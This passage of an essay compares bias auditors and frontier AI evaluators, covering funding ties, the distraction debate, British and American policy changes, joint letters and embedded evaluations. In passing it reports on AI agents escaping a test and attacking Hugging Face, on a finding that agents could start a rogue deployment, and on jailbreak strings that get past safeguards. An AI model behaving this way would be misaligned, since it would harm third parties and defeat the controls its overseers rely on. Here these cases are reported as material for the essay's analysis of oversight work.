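The distrust predates that autumn. In an interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru says that the billionaires who fund AI, among them Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, have talked about its threat to humanity for as long as they have been involved. She recalls asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and says he replied that climate change wouldn't kill every human, but AI could. She takes the underlying message to be that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

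Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also object to the ideas behind the money. They group effective altruism with several related movements under the acronym TESCREAL and argue that these movements inherit some of their thinking from eugenics. One of these movements, longtermism, holds that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Someone who counts trillions of possible future people may consider any injustice today small beside the risk of losing them all. People who work on discrimination can take this as advice to wait, and Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice".

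The movement does have links with frontier evaluation. METR's donors include pooled funds popular with effective altruists, and METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed mainly by Tallinn, for recommending grants to it. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic. For someone who already shares Gebru's view, these links are reason enough to keep away, whatever METR's reports contain, and they add to existing complaints about METR's personal ties to the companies.

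Frontier evaluators reply that their case doesn't need longtermism, because a danger that Hubinger expects within ten years would fall mostly on people alive now. They add that many of those who give the warnings do not profit from them. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

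Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. They also don't answer Lennard's argument, which is about the effect of the warnings and allows that the people giving them may be sincere. The evaluators' best answer to that argument is what they publish. METR's finding that agents inside four companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment is hardly an advertisement, and it doesn't help those companies avoid scrutiny.

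The two sides have also interpreted the same events differently. Roytburg and Miller count broad support for the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI research as common ground between safety and ethics. Gebru describes the letter as one of a series that powerful men write every few years, and finds it confusing that they promise both utopia and extinction.

### Does one worry crowd out another?

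The charge of distraction is partly a causal claim that evidence could support or refute. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, argues that critics must show both that talk of extinction has some effect, such as more hype and investment, and that this effect draws effort away from present harms. Either step could fail. The release of ChatGPT, for instance, may have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if fear did raise investment, more money for AI needn't mean less work on its harms. The paper treats a related complaint more favorably, accepting that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could well distract from current harms.

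Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe change what the public worries about. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

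Allies of frontier evaluators welcomed the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that people concerned about one AI risk are usually concerned about others too. It also points out that Hoes called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom" when announcing the study, so she is unlikely to have been biased towards this finding.

The experiment answers only part of the charge, though. Reading headlines for a few minutes isn't like living through months of news coverage. More importantly, a person can worry about two things at once, but foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the study weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites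 Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas on AI governance can make documented harms less visible. Their argument is about institutions, so an experiment on members of the public can't settle it.

Donor lists offer a partial test of whether catastrophic-risk work took money from bias auditing. If it did, some foundations would probably have moved from one to the other. No known foundation has funded both the League and METR, so METR's funding would probably not have gone to the League otherwise. This evidence is rough because it can't show what donors might have done without talk of extinction, and it doesn't cover competition for the time of officials and journalists.

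Warnings of extinction may not even hold the public's interest. A post like Coxon's can reach 150 million screens without getting its readers to campaign. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that extinction warnings haven't produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They had reason to want an accurate answer because they were looking for ways to win support for AI governance.

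Extinction warnings probably don't make the public care less about present harms, and whether they take money and official attention from those harms is largely untested. People may still believe they do both, and act on that belief, and the experiment probably hasn't changed many minds. An auditor who believes that a field exists to distract from her work won't want to join it. But nobody seems to have asked auditors on either side whether this is why they don't work together.

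### Employers and laboratories

The difference in targets is much easier to document. *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues), a collection of essays from American civil-rights groups, covers hiring software, housing and health near data centres, surveillance by immigration authorities, and elections. The many organisations responsible are employers, landlords, software vendors and public agencies. Researchers studying New York City's hiring law checked 391 employers. METR, by contrast, has piloted risk assessments with five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

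Both traditions have examined Amazon. Raji and Buolamwini included it in their retest of face-analysis products, and METR later worked on the risks of its most advanced models. The two groups still had no obvious occasion to meet, because they studied different products and Amazon disputed the retest but co-operated with METR.

Accountability auditors also have a practical reason to prefer narrower systems. In 2021 Cathy O'Neil wrote that she would never take on an audit of Facebook because its harms were too widespread and varied for any standard audit. A general-purpose model is even harder to audit because customers use it for almost anything. ORCAA begins an audit by asking whom a system could fail, and for GPT-5.6 Terra that list is open-ended.

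This explanation doesn't require guessing at motives, because the groups publish the names of the organisations they examine. It will probably matter less in future, because employers increasingly buy tools built on the models that frontier evaluators test. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, cites research on "algorithmic monocultures" in hiring, in which many employers rely on the same algorithm and could all reject an applicant it misjudges. She adds that vendors are unlikely to reveal many details of their products. An auditor looking for the cause of such a bias might have to go to the laboratory that trained the model.

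### Publicity and permission

When auditors from both traditions do reach the same company, they want different things from it. The League relies on publicity and campaigning, whereas METR's embedded staff can work only as long as Anthropic gives them access.

Working together would therefore have drawbacks for both sides. A campaigner who joined an embedded team would learn things she couldn't publish, and might have to keep quiet about a harm she had spent years exposing. An evaluator who appeared at a protest outside a company's office would make it easier for the company to refuse the next request for access, and a cautious evaluator can see this without being threatened.

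The need for permission explains the distance between the League and METR well, but it explains the distance between ORCAA and Apollo Research poorly, because both of them work for clients, charge fees and accept some confidentiality. If permission were the main obstacle, those two would be likely to work together, and they have shown little sign of doing so. Their clients want different services, which again points to the difference in targets. Academics who test public models by swapping names on résumés also don't need permission, and they could trade methods with frontier evaluators without either side losing anything.

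### Doubts about auditing itself

Some on the accountability side now doubt that audits are the right tool even for bias. The AI Now Institute argued in 2023 that audits were fast becoming the main policy response to harmful algorithms, although there was no agreement on audit standards or on what counts as harm. Technology companies were encouraging this and developing their own audit tools. The institute thought they had good reason to, because a company can absorb an audit as a cost of doing business much more easily than an outright ban on a practice.

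According to the institute, audits usually check how a system performs and don't examine the company's business model or power. They can also leave the people with the fewest resources to do most of the work of holding companies to account. The institute quotes Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who ask whether a system would be just even if it did its task perfectly. The question matters for face recognition, for example. After *Gender Shades*, the companies it audited made their products much better at classifying darker-skinned women. Someone who objects to police scanning crowds at all could see this improvement as helping police do something wrong more effectively.

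The institute does see value in some inspections. It credits independent audits such as *Gender Shades* with rallying campaigners, and it contrasts vague audits with investigations by regulators, who look for breaches of a clear rule. Its examples include the Australian competition regulator's case against the travel website Trivago and the British privacy regulator's investigation of Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition database.

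Readers who accept this critique see frontier auditing as the same mistake with more money involved. The companies write the frameworks that the auditors check, and they choose and pay the auditors. Joining the frontier audit industry would give it credibility that critics think it hasn't earned.

New York's experience supports the institute's critique, since almost every employer the researchers checked had posted no audit. The pollution audits in Gujarat are evidence against it, because plants cut their emissions once someone other than the plant chose and paid the auditor. The critique is strongest where an audit replaces a rule, but the auditors in Gujarat were enforcing a legal limit, which is the kind of rule the institute wants. No one could have enforced that limit without measuring emissions.

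Scepticism about audits explains the gap for only some of the accountability side. ORCAA sells audits and the League has carried them out, so neither can think them worthless. Some frontier evaluators, such as Ajeya Cotra, also have doubts, so scepticism could as easily have brought the two groups together as kept them apart.

### Training and hiring

Bias auditors come from economics, sociology, law and journalism as well as computer science, and many hold university posts. Frontier evaluators mostly hire engineers and machine-learning researchers who could otherwise work for an AI company. METR lists 25 technical staff, and none of them helped write *Gender Shades*, its retest, the pymetrics audit or the studies of New York's hiring law. This is weak evidence by itself, since few organisations of that size would employ anyone from so short a list, but it fits the co-authorship records,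 which also show two separate groups.

Engineers also often complain that the ethics field's calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. It may be fair to parts of AI ethics, but it doesn't describe bias auditing well, whose four-fifths rule is more exact than many of the frontier companies' thresholds. Engineers who judged accountability auditors by the vaguer writing in the wider ethics field would overlook the people whose methods are most like their own.

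Differences in training convincingly explain why the two groups start out as strangers, but less convincingly why they remain so. Karvonen and Marks, for example, learned enough about hiring discrimination to publish on it without changing careers.

### How governments divided the subjects

On February 14, 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would have a new team on criminal misuse.

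The government maintained that little had changed. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. Britain had therefore moved the subject to another office, but the institute had opened in 2023 with plans to study AI's effects on society as well as its dangers, and it was the only public body in the country with a large staff able to test the most advanced models.

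Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the turn towards defence and warned that advanced models are themselves a security risk because attackers can exploit their weaknesses. A frontier evaluator would agree with that warning. METR and Apollo Research have both worked with the renamed institute, which might have introduced them to accountability auditors but now has less reason to invite the auditors in.

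The American change went further and affected both groups. In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the US AI Safety Institute, sent the institute's research partners a new agreement. Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* describes it as an instruction to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the partners' objectives. B&T's *Trump Wants America First AI*, citing a report in *Wired*, says more precisely that the terms were removed from the skills the institute expected of its partners. The earlier agreement had encouraged partners to find and repair discrimination by gender, race, age or wealth, but the new one replaced this with a call to reduce "ideological biases".

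The British decision favoured frontier evaluation over work on bias, while the American one treated safety and fairness as parts of one unwelcome agenda. The American decision might have given the two groups a common cause, but frontier testing recovered sooner because it could be presented as national security work. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later in 2025, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that its group of outside partners dropped "safety" from its name in 2026.

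These government decisions came too late to explain how the gap began. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues set aside most of what bias auditors look for, and Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship records go back to 2020. Governments mostly copied a division that researchers had already made, and gave each side its own offices and budgets.

The two traditions are not completely separate in the United States. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium* (2026) lists "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations" among the renamed group's areas of work, alongside chemical and biological security. A research programme run for the US intelligence agencies to find weaknesses in language models has the same title. "Bias" there may mean slanted or unreliable answers to an analyst's question, and an expert on hiring discrimination who joined the group might find that no other member was there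 to discuss hiring.

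## Where have they met, and should they join?

The two groups have mostly met when both wanted something from AI companies, such as access to models or protection for outside testers. They have written papers, signed letters and run public events together, but have rarely audited a system together.

### Papers and letters

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) argued for letting auditors see inside a model. It reached accountability auditors mainly because it was presented at FAccT, the conference where Buolamwini and Gebru had published *Gender Shades*. Three of its 21 authors worked at Apollo Research, and most of the others were at universities, many of them working on AI safety. The paper has had more influence among frontier evaluators. Apollo Research cited it in September 2026 when arguing for embedded evaluators.

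The safe harbour that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024 had broader support. Signers of an open letter supporting it included Deborah Raji and Julia Angwin, the journalist who led ProPublica's investigation of software that predicts reoffending. Bias auditors had an interest in the proposal because companies' terms of service had obstructed their work for years.

Longpre, Kevin Klyman and more than thirty others went further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which comes closest to a joint paper by the two traditions. Its authors include Avijit Ghosh, one of the auditors of pymetrics, and Rumman Chowdhury, the founder of Parity. They also include Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a research centre that works on the risks of advanced AI, and Nicholas Carlini, who helped find the nonsense strings that make models answer dangerous requests.

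The paper takes three proposals from software security: a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of any kind of flaw and don't punish the people who report them, and a central office that passes each report to every developer whose models may share the flaw. The central office would have helped with the nonsense strings, many of which worked on several companies' models. The paper defines a flaw broadly, so a recruiter who finds that a model gives lower scores to applicants with Black names and a hacker who gets past its safeguards could fill in the same form.

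### Deborah Raji and the International AI Safety Report

Raji has probably done more than anyone else to connect the two groups. Shevlane and colleagues cited her work on audits, and in 2020 she and Roel Dobbe wrote a reply to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that helped define the safety field. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who later headed Anthropic and ARC, were among its authors. Raji and Dobbe examined real accidents and argued that the field's vocabulary centred on systems departing from their designers' intentions and left out the people and organisations around the system. In 2026 METR started to examine whole companies as well as single models, a step in the direction Raji and Dobbe had recommended.

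Raji also belonged to the writing group of the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and about a hundred experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report covered unreliable products, bias and loss of control in a single chapter on malfunctions. The second edition, published in February 2026, focused on emerging risks from frontier AI and dropped the section on bias.

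### Testing in public

Security teams had long paid hackers to find software bugs, and Chowdhury helped bring this practice into bias auditing. In 2021, when she led Twitter's work on machine-learning ethics, the company released the code of its image-cropping algorithm and offered prizes to people who found harms in it. The winner showed that the algorithm favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

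She later co-founded Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs public tests of AI. In August 2023 it helped organise one at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, with White House support. About 2,200 people held more than 17,000 conversations with language models from eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and earned points for making a model misbehave on one of 21 topics, which ranged from revealing a hidden credit card number to producing discriminatory statements.

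The crowd tested many topics, but each only lightly. If the conversations had been spread evenly, each model would have had about 100 on each topic, and a failure that occurs once in 5,000 attempts has only a 2% chance of appearing in 100. Fifty minutes is also far too short for the elicitation that frontier evaluators consider necessary. But a varied crowd can find harms that specialists wouldn't think of, and ordinary users are the most likely to encounter those harms.

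In October 2024 Humane Intelligence and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had researchers attack several AI systems. *Wired* reported the following August that the researchers had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. The government didn't publish the resulting report, and according to the magazine's sources, the institute held it back for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

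### The AI Evaluator Forum

The two traditions' most durable meeting place is the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, according to its *Governance* page. The Forum's twelve members include the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties nonprofit in Washington. Bak-Coleman, the Forum's sharpest critic, says most of its members grew on effective altruist money but names CDT as an exception.

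In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations. Transluce has used it for an evaluation about mental health, and METR for its *Frontier Risk Report*, so the standard already covers both harm to ordinary users and the danger of rogue deployments.

In September 2026, after several chief executives had called for embedded evaluators, the Forum published an open letter on how they should work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to:

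- choose evaluators who are independent and keep full editorial control;
- embed several organisations with different expertise;
- allow publication, with redactions only for purposes such as security and privacy;
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including through secure funding;
- give them the access of highly privileged employees.

The signatories, who all signed in a personal capacity, are an unusual mix of people from both traditions. They include Joy Buolamwini, Rumman Chowdhury and CDT's Miranda Bogen, along with Charles Foster of METR and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for warning that companies could lose control of AI. Chowdhury had earlier turned down audits when a company demanded to review them before release. The letter she signed accepts company redactions, including to protect intellectual property, a compromise that people from both traditions could support.

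The companies have followed the letter only in part. It says that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they examine. On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, a heavy user of Claude. OpenAI's pilot also falls short on access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Sam Altman's earlier pledge of employee-level access.

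None of the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have named comes from bias auditing. The nearest candidate is Hugging Face, which has employed several AI ethics researchers, including Ghosh, and which Anthropic says it is in early discussions with. So far, the accountability auditors who signed the letter have helped frontier evaluators get inside the companies but have gained little access for their own work. The letter also calls for broader access for independent researchers and describes embedded evaluation as a complement to it.

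### Lessons from accountants and product testers

*Frontier AI Auditing* came out in January 2026 with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), headed by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues take much of their design from financial auditing. They propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that inspects the auditors of listed companies. The nonprofit could revoke auditors' accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing firms and AI companies.

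The paper by Brundage and colleagues also draws on product safety. One of its 48 authors works at UL Solutions, the testing company whose mark appears on electrical goods. Fire insurers backed UL's predecessor in the 1890s because they paid when faulty wiring burned buildings down. Brundage and colleagues likewise hope that insurers and government buyers will require audits before most laws do. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. This would address a gap in all 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored, none of which listed what would make its findings out of date.

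The paper's executive summary draws its comparisons from financial statements, consumer products, food supply chains and security testing, and doesn't mention bias audits. Yet New York City's hiring law has the longest record of compulsory AI audits, including the trouble caused by letting employers exempt themselves. The Illinois law avoids much of that trouble by using revenue and computing power to decide which developers it covers. The standards for its auditors are still missing, and whoever writes them could still study why New York's published audits revealed so little.

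Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly credits established practice in other high-stakes industries. It proposes building each evaluation around a developer's safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. The auditors of pymetrics had done almost exactly this with the company's promise to meet the four-fifths rule. Their contract also shows the method's weakness, because it let them check whether the company kept its promise but not whether it had promised enough. Apollo's evaluators should therefore be free to add claims that the developer would rather not make.

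Apollo Research began testing its approach at OpenAI in November. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how a team of six spent four months there studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The auditors of pymetrics had the same right, but ORCAA apparently lacked it after the HireVue audit.

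### What a survey of bias auditors could teach

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithm audits or closely related work. They received 152 responses to an anonymous survey and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They found that without shared standards, a company's claim that its product had passed an audit was hard to check and might even make harm worse.

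"Who Audits the Auditors?" makes six recommendations to lawmakers. It says they should require independent audits against clear standards, make auditors disclose their main findings for others to review, and set up ways to evaluate and perhaps accredit auditors. They should also require companies to tell people when an algorithm makes decisions about them, create standard ways to report real harms, and involve the people most likely to be harmed in the audits.

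Frontier evaluators already want most of the first three. They have given the other three less attention, and recent incidents suggest they should give them more. Goyal and colleagues report that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger mandatory reporting in California. The state's law covers only a few kinds of event, such as deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the agents had escaped from a test. A broader duty to report harm, and to notify any organisation whose systems an agent had entered, would have covered the attack.

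Evaluators could involve people at risk even when a catastrophe could affect everyone, because many threats have likely first victims. These include hospitals whose networks an AI-assisted attacker might break into, and their staff know which failures would be hardest to recover from. If Hugging Face becomes an evaluator at Anthropic, it will bring its experience of being attacked by AI agents.

The survey would be worth repeating among frontier evaluators. They work under non-disclosure agreements and depend on companies for future access, so an anonymous questionnaire might reveal how often companies have narrowed a test or delayed a report. The field is small enough for a survey to reach nearly everyone, but that would also make respondents easier to identify, so the organisers would have to protect their anonymity.

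### The case for joining

The most practical reason to join is to set shared standards, since the two groups still use "audit" for different things. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Bogen imagined allies who agree that auditing matters and discover too late that "you only meant frontier models, I actually meant classifiers". Both groups could use the same rules on conflicts of interest, disclosure and the right to publish.

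The two groups could also share an accreditation body. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered certificates with endorsements for specialities, so one person could qualify to test for discrimination and another to examine risks of losing control of AI. A single body would need only one set of rules on independence and one way of punishing auditors who break them. But Buolamwini was a graduate student when she tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and probably no board would have accredited her. Accreditation should therefore be required only for audits that a law mandates, not for testing a product and publishing the results.

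Brundage and colleagues would give a legal safe harbour to auditors who follow established best practices. If frontier evaluators alone defined those practices, they might require security arrangements that suit a laboratory's secret models but that a journalist working with only a laptop couldn't afford. Accountability auditors therefore have a strong reason to help define them.

Joining forces would help both groups press for access. METR is small, and critics can dismiss it as too close to the companies and to effective altruism, a charge that is hard to make against Buolamwini. According to Goyal and colleagues, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. A broad coalition might have won better terms, especially if it had included some of the organisations that had complained publicly.

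Bias auditors would gain from frontier evaluators' contacts. Through them, someone might be able to take Karvonen and Marks's method of editing out racial signals and try it on a model whose weights are secret.

### The case for staying apart

Many of the skills don't transfer. Someone who can tell whether a job requirement is lawful may not know how to read a model's training records. The four questions in Apollo's pilot all concern models that subvert their controls. A merged organisation would have to pay for both kinds of expertise, and might well give bias auditors expensive access that, judging by Goyal and colleagues' simulations, adds little to their results.

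The more serious danger is that frontier AI evaluation would absorb bias auditing. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with at least three areas: the monitoring of a company's own AI agents, the controls and permissions on them, and whether its models are aligned. These are sensible priorities for risks that arise inside a company, but if regulators came to treat such assessments as the whole audit, it would not cover discrimination. The *International AI Safety Report* has already dropped bias from its scope, though its editors did so openly and may have expected other bodies to cover it.

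Frontier evaluators could also lose out. A law that required auditors to check every model for a hundred harms on a fixed budget would leave little for a rare danger that takes a team months to examine. The two groups would also share opponents. If frontier evaluators had worked in the same organisations as bias auditors in 2025, they might have recovered more slowly from the American government's changes.

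Above all, some auditors must be able to work without a company's goodwill. The AI Now Institute treats audits by journalists and researchers who have no contract as a separate category. It cites *Gender Shades* and a review of police face recognition in London by Evani Radiya-Dixit, then at the University of Cambridge. Her 2022 review found that the police's use of the technology failed to meet legal and ethical standards. An auditor who needed the police's permission would have found it harder to publish that. If the best-known independent critics worked inside AI companies, fewer people would be left to criticise the companies or the embedded evaluators.

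### Who should do which audit?

CDT offers a middle position, in which the groups stay separate but agree on how to describe their work. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) argues that four aims lie behind nearly every assessment: to understand a system, judge whether it is adequate, explain it to others, or change somebody's behaviour. Bogen's team sorted assessments from industry, universities and governments by scope, from an open search for any harm to a single measurement against a fixed limit, and by independence, from a developer's own staff to outsiders whom the company can't restrict.

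The table applies the two scales to examples from both traditions. Bogen herself placed companies' pre-release red teaming and New York's bias audits, and she puts the audits between medium and high independence. The other placements are approximate.

| Scope | Low independence | Medium independence | High independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: any harm | Staff probe a new model before release | Twitter's prizes for finding harms | An outsider reports an unexpected flaw |
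| Structured: a set list of harms | A platform's own risk assessment | Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act | Radiya-Dixit's review of police face recognition |
| Focused: one harm in depth | Anthropic's report on automated research | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Obermeyer's study of hospital software |
| Specific: one measurement | pymetrics' own four-fifths tests | New York's bias audits | *Gender Shades* |

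Most frontier evaluation that needs a company's secrets falls in the middle column, and nearly all the examples in the right column come from accountability auditors. Bogen attributes this to a tradeoff between access and freedom, since outsiders who can say what they like often can't see enough to check a company's data. She thinks laws can change this tradeoff, for example by protecting whistleblowers. She also recommends three practices that frontier evaluators could adopt without learning hiring law: deciding before a test what result would worry them, naming the version they tested, and paying people without technical training to take part.

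The map doesn't show how much money each square should get, which is what the two groups would argue about most if they had to share a budget. It also classifies audits by type, not by how well they are done, so New York's audits rank respectably on it despite their poor record.

The CDT position does suggest how the groups could cooperate without merging. Suppose a bias auditor wants to know whether GPT-5.6 Terra favours some applicants because of a racial signal in its internal activity. She could write the matched résumés, set the threshold in advance and publish both. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI could then run the résumés through the model, apply Karvonen and Marks's method to the weights and report how much the gap changed. The auditor would sign no agreement with OpenAI, so she could publish her own tests of the public model without the company's approval. Readers could then compare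 the two sets of results, and any disagreement would need explaining.
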